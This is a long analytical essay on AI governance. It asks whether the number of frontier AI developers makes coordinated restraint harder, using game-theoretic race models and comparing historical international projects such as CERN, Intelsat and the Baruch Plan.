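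Stopping sales would also leave developers with the chips they already have, so they could continue training at their current scale. It would still slow them down considerably, because they are growing so fast. OpenAI's compute more than quadrupled in 2025, and a company growing at that rate would have to stop expanding without new chips. People could still use open-weight models they had already downloaded, but running and improving them would become more expensive.

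The owners of these chokepoints currently use them to make money. SpaceX, for example, rents computing power to Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with its own. If SpaceX cut them off, they might reasonably suspect that it wanted to remove competitors, even if it cited safety. Altman's "Eliezer plan" depends on the same kind of power over other companies' compute, which is a reason to have a public body make decisions about restraint rather than a rival developer.

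### Which way the field is moving

Development would become less fragmented if the leading companies' share of compute kept growing and others could not keep up with less compute. That share is already growing, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. Epoch thinks the top developers may control a much larger share within a few years. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, also predicted that the leading companies' share would grow by the end of 2027, with the largest two or three at 15–20%. OpenAI was not far below that two years earlier.

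The others might not fall behind, however. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about 10²⁵ operations to train V4 Pro, which it released in April 2026. That is around a seventh of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5, yet the two models have nearly the same score. DeepSeek released its model more than eight months later, when better methods were available. If this pattern continues, setting the record may become too expensive for all but two or three companies, while a dozen others stay within a year of it. Cheaper training methods and stronger open-weight models would keep the field fragmented even as the hardware became more concentrated.

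Concentration also would not produce coordination by itself. From early 2024 to the end of 2025, the five largest owners increased their share of the world's compute by eight percentage points. Over roughly the same period, the best capability score began to rise more than twice as fast as before, and OpenAI expanded its compute about 17-fold in two years. The effective number of developers does not measure coordination, since it would be the same whether the five companies in the table agreed on every training run or on none.

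The more concentrated AI development is, the fewer organisations would have to accept a limit, but the number also depends on what the limit covers. A rule for models that set a new record would have applied to only three companies since 2023. A rule for models as capable as the best of a year ago would now have to cover about ten companies in two rival countries, and other people already have copies of some of these models on their own computers.

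## Why the number of developers matters for restraint

A limit that has to cover ten companies in two rival countries seems much harder to keep than one that covers three. The argument that restraint will fail because there are many developers relies on this intuition. The number of developers could matter in two ways. Developers may honestly disagree about what is dangerous, in which case the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Or they may agree about the danger and race anyway because each is afraid of losing to the others. More developers usually make both problems worse, but how much worse depends on factors other than their number.

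### The most optimistic developer

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a problem that can arise when several people, all wanting what is best for the world, can each take some step alone. Each estimates whether the step would do more good than harm. If it would in fact do more harm, one person who overestimates its value is enough to make it happen. They call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead, and temperatures fall for everyone.

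Suppose n developers decide independently, and each has a probability p of taking a dangerous step by mistake. All of them hold back with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one takes the step with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5%, this probability is 10% for two developers, 23% for five and 40% for ten.

The 5% is only an illustration, and p would vary widely with the step. Bostrom and colleagues calculate p from the size of people's errors. In their example, the step's true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so each person has about a 16% chance of thinking the step would do good. With four people, at least one takes it about half the time. If the true value were −3, each person's chance would be about 0.1%, and even ten people would take the step only about 1% of the time. The curse is mainly a problem with close calls. Publishing the weights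 of a strong model may be one, because the benefits are real and experts disagree about the risks.

This calculation leaves out what companies stand to gain. A developer that will profit from a release has a reason to judge the risk to be low, so p could be higher for a company than for a disinterested scientist with the same evidence.

### How independent the developers are

The formula assumes that AI developers' errors are independent, which they probably aren't. Developers read the same research, copy one another's methods and sometimes train on the outputs of one another's models. Suppose ten developers belonged to two groups of five, and the members of each group always reached the same decision. There would be only two independent decisions, and the chance of a mistake would fall from 40% to 10%. If all ten always agreed, the chance would be 5%, the same as for one developer.

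This is only partly reassuring, because developers who share the same errors are less able to catch one another's mistakes. When errors are independent, nine developers will usually see what the tenth has missed, and can warn it or prepare. If all ten rely on the same faulty test, they make the same mistake together and nobody is left to object. Copying can also spread a mistake, since the others have much less reason to hold back once one developer has released a dangerous kind of model.

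Developers also differ in caution, which can matter more than their number. If nine developers each have a 1% chance of taking the step and a tenth has a 40% chance, the average is still about 5%, but the chance that at least one takes it is 45%. Merging the nine cautious developers into a single project with a 1% chance would lower that only to 41%. If all ten had each started with a 5% chance, merging nine of them into a project with a 5% chance would have lowered it from 40% to 10%. Merging developers who are already careful achieves little, but they are probably the most likely to volunteer.

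### Sharing a decision without sharing a laboratory

The remedies that Bostrom and colleagues suggest don't require developers to merge. Developers could pool their evidence before deciding. Each could also require a larger estimated benefit before acting, because a developer that is alone in favour has probably made a mistake. In one version of the model, each person in a group of two should act only if the benefit they estimate is greater than about half a standard deviation of the error in such estimates. In a group of four, it should be greater than one standard deviation.

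The developers could also hold a majority vote and abide by it. With five developers and a 5% chance of error each, three would have to be wrong for the vote to go wrong. If their errors were independent, this would happen about 0.1% of the time, compared with 5% for one developer deciding alone and 23% for five deciding separately. The curse is therefore an argument for shared decisions more than for a shared laboratory. American microbiologists made a shared decision in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. They kept to the suspension until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the following year.

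A vote helps only if the losers respect it. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for excluding a country that wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. They also admit that history may not support their advice to conform. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to argue that acting alone has generally been beneficial. That may be true of whistleblowers and scientists, but it is little reassurance where one mistake could be irreversible. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues more narrowly that the curse is not a flaw of collective action for every kind of agent. People who know about it and allow for their own fallibility can avoid much of it.

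The same arithmetic applies to agreements that need everyone's consent. If ten governments must all ratify a good treaty, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty fails 40% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example. Adding participants raises both the chance that one of them takes a harmful step and the chance that one blocks a useful agreement, unless a majority can decide for all of them.

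### A race between teams

Restraint can also fail among developers who fully understand the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI and assumes that being first brings a very large advantage.

Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

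Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s and have the same chance of winning, 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and its AI would then be less safe, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. In equilibrium, this reduction equals the gain, so s = μ/(en), or s = 1 (complete safety) if μ/(en) is greater than 1.

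Suppose μ = 1, which means that a team that drops every precaution gains an advantage equal to the gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams. With two teams and e = 1, s is 1/2 and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, s falls to 1/5 and the risk rises to 80%. Each team is less likely to win when there are five, so it has less to lose by making its own AI unsafe.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. For μ = 1, the risks of disaster are:

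| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every row, five teams are more dangerous than two, and less enmity makes the race safer. But more teams lower the risk when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five. If everyone knows everyone's capability, it instead rises from about 10% to 22%, because the best two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams alone.

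These percentages depend on simplifying assumptions and are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams have the same enmity, that only the winner's safety matters, and that no team can stop or make an agreement. In their model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety and face no risk, so the model also leaves out the mistakes a single project could make.

### What rivals know about each other

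The top row of the table always has the lowest risk, which suggests that information increases risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, agree that states are safest when they don't know even their own capability. In practice, states will usually know their own capability. Whether they should also know their rival's depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning.

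When states learn that their capabilities are far apart, they feel less pressure to race, because the one behind is unlikely to win and the one ahead is unlikely to be overtaken. If they learn that they are close, they cut safety in order to win. In a two-state model, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this danger outweighs the benefit of knowing each other's capability only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise, it is safer for both states to know.

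Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly to catch up. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40. Sputnik, by contrast, publicly proved Soviet progress, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals into a race. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

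AI developers can see from public test scores how close they are to one another, often only a few months apart. It is less clear whether winning the race would be decisive. The lead has changed hands several times since 2023 and the other companies have remained competitive, which suggests that small leads have mattered fairly little so far. If AI began to improve itself rapidly, a lead of a few months might be decisive, and public scores would become more dangerous.

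This is awkward for limits, because inspectors could reveal how far each side has got. But the model doesn't allow the states to make agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that when states do make them, information can have a different effect, because each state can make its restraint depend on the other's. Inspectors might provide most of this benefit by reporting whether a developer is keeping to the limit, without revealing how good its best model is.

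The model also covers races in which either the winner's or the loser's tests can cause a disaster. Both states then take less care, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. With ten developers, each would presumably get an even smaller share of the benefit.

### Two games with different outcomes

In these models, the teams choose only how carefully to build. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, a long post for the research group AI Impacts, asks whether building is in their interest at all. She starts with an ordinary arms race between two players. Building weapons costs 1, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

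| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **A builds** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

Whatever B does, A does better by building, since 9 is better than 0 and −1 is better than −10. The same is true for B. Both therefore build and end up with −1, although both would prefer 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back does little to change the outcome, because each player gains by breaking the promise even if the other keeps theirs.

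Grace then adds a 50% chance that any building at all leads to a disaster, which costs each player 10. A sole builder now pays 1 and has an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 10, so it expects −1:

| Assurance game | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

If B holds back, A does better by holding back too, but if B builds, A does better by building, because −6 is better than −10. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. An agreement to hold back is now stable, since a player who expects a disaster half the time gains nothing by defecting. But mutual building is also stable, because neither player has a reason to stop alone.

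The type of game depends on the chance of disaster, d. With the other numbers unchanged, a sole builder expects a payoff of 9 − 20d, which is positive when d is below 45%. The players are then in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 45% and 90%, they are in an assurance game. Above 90%, building is a mistake whatever the other player does. Grace compares very dangerous AI to eating sand, which the whole world avoids without a treaty because almost nobody would benefit from it. The number of players then hardly matters, as long as they all understand the danger.

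The 45% threshold assumes that a disaster would be only as bad as winning would be good. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, lets the two differ and ignores the cost of building. The game then changes when d reaches W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss in a disaster. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of an AI takeover at 10% or more. If they also think a disaster would be at least nine times as bad as winning would be good, they have no selfish reason to build while everyone else holds back.

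Developers may not weigh the outcomes that way. A commenter on the post points out that an executive who hopes AI will end ageing could see a delay as a threat to their own survival, which would make winning soon much more valuable to them. A developer's behaviour also depends on its own estimate of the danger, even if that estimate is wrong.

### Why trust gets harder with numbers

In the assurance game, A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, then holding back is worth −10(1 − q) to A on average, and building is worth −q − 6(1 − q). Holding back is better only if q is above 80%. Two developers who would both prefer mutual restraint will therefore both build if each thinks the other is only 75% likely to hold back.

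Now suppose A has several rivals, and it would be hurt as much by any one of them building as it was by B. A must be 80% sure that none of them will build before it holds back. If it treats their choices as independent, it needs to be about 95% sure of each of four rivals, or about 98% sure of each of nine. The arithmetic is the same as in the unilateralist's curse, but here a developer can build just because it fears that someone will defect, even if nobody would have.

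Disagreement about the danger makes this worse. Suppose A puts the chance of disaster at 50% and B puts it at 10%. B expects to gain by building, whether or not A builds. If A knows this, it will build too, even though it thinks both would be far better off holding back. Unlike in the unilateralist's curse, where the optimist acts alone, an optimist in an assurance game can lead other developers to build, even if they would have kept an agreement among themselves.

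Some people conclude from this that racing is unavoidable. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes Aschenbrenner's view that any arms control in a tight race would be extremely unstable, because the potential gains from superintelligence are so large and breaking out of an agreement is so easy. It also quotes the writer Hunter Ash, who points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building AGI and using it are the same act. A country that kept its word while a rival secretly succeeded would have no way to retaliate.

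The post replies that the fear of losing doesn't turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, because that fear doesn't affect whether a developer should build when everyone else holds back. This is correct, but the fear also increases the trust needed for restraint. In the assurance game above, if the harm from losing to a successful rival were 20 instead of 10, A would have to be 90% sure that B would hold back, instead of 80%. An agreement would still be stable once both sides believed in it, but it would be harder for them to reach that belief.

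In an assurance game, inspectors would therefore mainly have to reassure developers who already want to hold back, and one trusted inspectorate could raise a developer's confidence in all nine rivals at once. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspectors would have to catch cheats, and the expected punishment would have to be larger than the gain from cheating, which is 9 in the first game.

### Coalitions, leads and single projects

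Restraint does not require every developer to take part if the participants control most of the compute. Outsiders would matter only if they could take the dangerous step with the remaining compute. A coalition also needs less trust than restraint by every developer, since each of four members would have to be about 93% sure of the other three. Ownership of AI chips is probably concentrated enough to make such a coalition conceivable.

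It might not last long, however. If outsiders had a tenth of the compute that a dangerous system needs today, and the requirement fell each year to a third of what it was the year before, they would have enough after about two years without buying another chip. The coalition would have to restrict the outsiders' hardware further or use the time to find safer methods. Restraint by the members would not be enough either. In the example of nine cautious developers and a reckless one, nearly all the danger came from the reckless one, so the coalition would need some way to deny it chips.

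A large lead could let the front runner be more cautious. In the race model with full information, the leading team's safety is its lead divided by the enmity (e). At e = 1, a lead of 0.2 gives only 20% safety, and the team takes full precautions only with a lead of 1. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But a hostile country that is far behind may think that recklessness is its only chance. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that earlier work by Stafford found a wider gap to be safer when enmity was low and more dangerous when it was high.

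Even a developer without a lead may do best by being careful. In one of Grace's spreadsheet models, a rival puts all its effort into speed, and its victory would be somewhat worse than the developer's own. The developer's best response is still to give up the race and put all its effort into safety, because half of that work also makes the rival's AI safer. This result depends on the rival using the research. Grace says her models are probably not very good, and she uses them to show that the case for racing depends heavily on the assumptions.

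Merging all developers into one project would end the race, but it wouldn't prevent mistakes. If the project had a 5% chance of error at each dangerous decision, it would more likely than not have made at least one error after 14 decisions. Ten independent developers with the same chance of error would reach that point after two decisions each. The project's chance of error would depend on who decides. A director who decides alone is as fallible as any one developer. A voting board could do much better, but only if its members don't all rely on the same staff and tests. A common project would therefore need outside reviewers who can run their own tests.

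### How to tell which game it is

The race between developers doesn't show that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer may build in other games too if it expects its rivals to. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares them to chess champions who have misunderstood how to win and play hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers.

The best evidence of whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game would be what a developer does when it is sure the others have stopped. It would keep building in a prisoner's dilemma, secretly if necessary, but would stop too in an assurance game. A pause that rivals can't check is much less informative, because they may keep building for fear that it is a trick.

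Developers would also treat inspection differently depending on what they want. A developer that wants mutual restraint gains by proving that it is holding back, so it should be willing to open its data centres if the others open theirs, whereas one that wants to defect would rather inspect others and keep its own sites closed. A refusal would be stronger evidence that a developer wants to defect if it also turned down a method of inspection that kept its trade secrets safe.

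New evidence of danger could also reveal which game developers are in. If a serious accident or a convincing experiment persuaded them that the risk was higher than they had thought, those whose situation had become an assurance game should start asking for an agreement. Developers who accepted the evidence but still wanted to be free to build while others stopped would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma.

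Developers' statements are weaker evidence. Hassabis's conditional support for a pause is what a player in an assurance game should say, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma could safely say the same. Governments could learn more by proposing that every frontier developer pause for a few weeks, with inspectors to confirm it, and seeing which ones agreed.

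## What earlier international projects show

Rival states have built expensive technology together, including a space station and a fusion reactor. None of these projects offered a decisive military or commercial advantage or required the rest of the world to stay out of the field. In 1946 the United States suggested shared ownership of a decisive technology, atomic energy, but the Soviet Union would not accept the proposed terms.

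### CERN

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954. *Particle accelerators as a path to intergovernmental collaboration* (2026) traces the laboratory's origins to scientists who wanted to bring European researchers back together after the war. CERN now has 25 member states. Each has one vote on the governing council and pays according to its national income. Together they contribute more than a billion Swiss francs a year. The laboratory's discoveries include the Higgs boson, found in 2012.

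CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Members therefore had no secrets to protect or market to divide. Particle beams did have applications in medicine and industry, but any country could adopt them. CERN also did not try to stop others from doing the same research. The United States built its own large accelerators, the Soviet bloc opened a joint laboratory at Dubna in 1956, and Italy and West Germany kept national laboratories while belonging to CERN.

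GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, asks whether a CERN for AI should train frontier models, build socially useful applications or do basic research. CERN itself is a good precedent for basic research but provides little guidance on frontier models, which members would want to keep from their rivals.

### ITER and the International Space Station

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, grew out of a 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement to build it in 2006. The EU contributes about 45% of the construction costs and the others about 9% each, mostly by making parts. A council of the members runs the project, largely by consensus. In 2006 the members expected to spend about €5 billion on construction and start experiments in 2016. The cost has since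 passed €20 billion, and the current plan is to start research in 2034. One reason for the delays is that every member wanted its own industry to learn to make the difficult components, so factories on three continents have had to produce parts that fit together.

The International Space Station has a clearer leader in NASA, the American space agency, though the partners try to reach consensus. The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and 11 European countries signed the station's current agreement in 1998, and crews have lived on it continuously since November 2000. Estimates of the total cost usually exceed $100 billion. The United States brought Russia into the project in 1993, partly to give Russian rocket engineers a reason not to sell their skills to other countries. The partnership has continued through the war in Ukraine, partly because the Russian section has provided most of the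 propulsion and the American section most of the electricity, so neither side could easily run the station alone.

Forethought wants to create that kind of mutual dependence by splitting a finished AI model between governments. But the station's partners had little to fear from one another's success in orbit. China has never been a member. American law has severely restricted NASA's dealings with it since 2011, and China built its own station instead.

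### The Human Genome Project

Publicly funded laboratories in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, for about $3 billion. The funding agencies and laboratories coordinated the work themselves, without a treaty or voting shares, and in 1996 they agreed to publish new data within 24 hours.

In 1998 Craig Venter's company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the human genome in three years for about a tenth of the budget of the publicly funded Human Genome Project. The public project moved up its own timetable in response, and the two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000. Celera could use the public project's data throughout.

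Coral, in *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence*, prefers the Human Genome Project to nuclear weapons as a model for AI because it turned a revolutionary technology to public benefit. The model is less encouraging for people who want a common project so that development can slow down, because a single private competitor was enough to make a large public consortium hurry.

### Intelsat

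Satellite communication, unlike particle physics, was valuable to both businesses and governments. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) therefore treats Intelsat as proof that several countries can build a commercially and strategically important technology together.

The US Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 to set up a global satellite system with other countries. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors, about $2 billion in today's money. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed an interim agreement that made Intelsat the owner of the system and COMSAT its manager. Members contributed capital and paid for what they used. In return they received satellite service, a share of the profits and free access to the technology.

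Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1% at the start and guaranteed it at least 50.5% later. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% on top of the American share, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so if all three sided with the United States, Europe could delay such a decision but not block it.

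Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent by 1969. It then kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for more than a decade. A permanent agreement in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and took management away from COMSAT. Competition from regional satellites and undersea cables later weakened Intelsat's position, and its members privatised it in 2001.

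The United States could have built the Intelsat system alone, and no other country forced it to share. It wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and a system it imposed alone would have been worse propaganda. It also wanted to forestall the telephone company AT&T, which was planning a network that would mainly have served rich countries. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. Intelsat therefore shows that a dominant country will share when others' participation is part of its goal, but not that close competitors will share.

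The Americans also kept the Soviet Union out of the negotiations to found Intelsat because they feared it would delay the talks. Moscow launched a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Intelsat's interim agreement did not allow regional systems, but Intelsat had no power over countries that never joined. The AGI project that Forethought modelled on Intelsat would need a monopoly, in law or in practice.

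### What the Baruch Plan proposed

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, President Truman's representative on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, offered to give them up if an international authority took control of atomic energy everywhere. This is the closest historical parallel to a common AI project, because the authority would have both developed and policed the technology.

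The idea came from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which a group of consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, had written for the State Department that spring. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the consultants did not believe inspection would be enough, because a country with its own reactors could always divert some of the material to bombs. They wanted a UN body to own all the world's uranium and carry out every dangerous activity itself, while countries could do the rest under licence.

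Baruch's speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), set out the main powers of the proposed Atomic Development Authority:

- It would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, and would inspect and license the others.
- It alone could do research on atomic explosives, so that it would know enough to recognise a secret bomb programme.
- It would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world.
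- Countries that broke the rules would face certain punishment, which no member of the UN Security Council could veto.

The speech gave no budget, and the only rule it gave about voting was the one that removed the veto.

A monopoly would also have made cheating easier to recognise. If only the authority had been allowed to run dangerous plants, any such plant in other hands would have been an "unambiguous danger signal", and inspectors would not have had to work out what its owners intended. This is also a reason to prefer a common AI project to licences for several developers. Inspectors would only have to find large training runs outside the project, without judging which were safe.

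The Acheson-Lilienthal plan spread nuclear plants across countries in case the international authority collapsed. Countries could then seize the plants on their territory, and the plan aimed for a strategic balance between them. Forethought's treaty would divide computing power less evenly, with half of it in the United States.

Baruch made the plan harsher than the report by adding the punishments and the loss of the veto. He also left mining and refining largely to private industry. Time's *Faces to the Sun* describes delegates who applauded his speech and then privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Some American critics thought the clause was also pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided, and if they were unwilling to fight, a vote would not protect them.

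### The Soviet objection and the order of steps

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with his own plan. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, measures to ensure that countries obeyed the ban would come only after it was in force.

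The Soviet government expected the United States and its allies to dominate any international authority. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, thought such a body would probably be American in practice. Inspectors might also find the sites that American bombers would need to hit. Documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies in November 1946, but he wanted them within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

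Both governments said they wanted a world without atomic bombs. They disagreed about who should take the first risk.

| Plan | First steps | Last steps | Who is exposed if the process stops halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | Survey of uranium; inspection and control | The US gives up its bombs | The Soviet Union, which has revealed its resources to a country that still has bombs |
| Soviet | The US destroys its bombs | Countries set up controls | The United States, which has disarmed without knowing what the Soviet Union is building |

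Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, understood the Soviet position. He thought the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages: the Americans did not know how far its research had got or how much uranium it had. Baruch was asking it to disclose both before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating.

Negotiators often handle this kind of problem by dividing a bargain into small, matching steps. That was hard in 1946 because the two sides had such different things to offer. The United States had bombs and factories, while the Soviet Union had mostly information, which it couldn't take back once revealed. Zaidi and Dafoe think a fair exchange would have been easier to find if the two countries had been equally strong.

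An AI project would face a similar choice, since somebody has to contribute the first frontier model. If the leading developer hands over its weights and the project then collapses, the other members may keep copies. Brundage's idea of small matching contributions avoids a large initial contribution. It works best for things both sides have and can withdraw, such as computing time, and much less well for weights and research secrets.

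### Whether a better plan could have succeeded

A different order of steps would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The United States was bringing its soldiers home and relied on the bomb to deter the much larger Soviet army in Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda, and conclude that the failure had too many causes for clearer policymaking to have prevented it. Summerscales (2026) recounts in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that Oppenheimer called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

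On 31 December 1946, ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan had no chance of being adopted because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

Overconfidence in the American lead also played a part. In 1944 two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Many officials preferred to believe that Soviet industry was too backward and that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The combined American and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. American leaders who think they are far ahead in AI might also decide that an agreement can wait, and might be wrong for similar reasons.

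The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was much more modest. It checks and regulates nuclear material but does not own it. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post, concludes that a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than limited, targeted enforcement. The agency's survival supports this, but limited enforcement did not stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Summerscales notes that France, India and Pakistan received help with peaceful nuclear technology and later built weapons.

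### The cases compared

Four conditions help explain why some of these projects went ahead and the Baruch Plan did not. The ratings below are rough. "Able to go alone" means able, when the project began, to build something comparable without it.

| Project | Commercial value | Military value | Able to go alone | Restraint on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Low | Low | The US and the Soviet Union | None |
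| Intelsat | High | Moderate | The US | None; regional systems barred to members until 1973 |
| ITER | Low for decades | Low | Several, at great cost | None |
| Space Station | Low | Low | The US and Russia | None |
| Human Genome Project | Moderate | Low | Several countries and at least one firm | None |
| Baruch Plan | Uncertain, with high hopes | Very high | The US; the Soviet Union by August 1949 | Complete |
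| Frontier AI | Very high | High and growing | About ten developers in two countries | None at present |

AI differs from all the successful projects in at least two ways. It has great commercial and military value, whereas the projects in which rivals worked together had little of either. More organisations can also develop it alone. Intelsat had one clear leader whose terms the others had to accept, and even the Baruch Plan would have had a good chance if just two powers had agreed. Several American and Chinese AI developers could continue even if the others merged.

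The last column matters most for people who want a common project to slow AI development. A laboratory can do excellent physics while a rival does the same work elsewhere, so CERN never needed to restrain anyone. A cautious AI project would need outsiders to stop or stay well behind. Of these six cases, only the Baruch Plan tried to restrain outsiders. An allied project that aimed only to outpace its rivals would have better precedents, such as Intelsat, which did outpace its rivals.

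Six cases can't establish a rule, particularly when writers on AI picked most of them because they seemed relevant. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch Plan is in effect a single observation, and that one large shock might have changed the result. The cases do show that it would be new for rivals to pool their weapons programmes. Rivals have sometimes worked together on technology for monitoring each other's programmes, as American and Soviet scientists did in a 1988 joint test of seismic methods, which Hastings-Woodhouse cites.

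### Where the comparisons break down

Private companies own most AI chips and leading models, whereas in 1946 governments owned the atomic bombs, the factories and most of the secrets, so an agreement between two governments could have covered nearly everything. Intelsat offers some guidance, since the American government overrode AT&T's plans and gave half of COMSAT's shares to telephone companies and other carriers. But the government controlled the rockets that AT&T needed to launch its satellites. It has no similar leverage over AI companies unless it creates some by law.

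Satellites were also easier to share because armed forces could keep their secrets on separate systems. But the same AI model can write software for a bank and look for weaknesses in an enemy's network, so a government that shared it with partners for commercial reasons would also be sharing a military tool.

**Ease of copying.** The atomic plans of 1946 aimed to control uranium, because knowledge alone could not make a bomb. Planners thought uranium was rare, but by the 1950s prospectors had found much more of it, and owning every mine was no longer practical. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. They are harder to produce than uranium ore, which makes them easier to control, but more efficient training could weaken that control, much as new deposits did for uranium. Stolen model weights are a further problem with no atomic equivalent, because anyone with enough chips can run them immediately.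 A commenter on a forum copy of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought the difficulty of stopping the technology from spreading could by itself make a multilateral project undesirable.

Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what atomic weapons could do, and a world war had made radical ideas respectable. Zaidi and Dafoe think both helped make a plan for international ownership official American policy. The worst risks of AI are harder to picture, and the evidence for them is more theoretical. The military value of nuclear weapons also levels off once a country can be sure of retaliating, so a superpower can accept a limit without falling behind. There is no obvious point at which the military value of AI levels off.

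Some differences favour cooperation. Today's great powers know far more about each other than Washington and Moscow did in 1946, and their interests are less opposed. The United States also needs Dutch and Taiwanese companies to make its best chips, whereas it could build satellites alone. Its allies could therefore ask for more than Intelsat's members received, though hard bargaining would take time.

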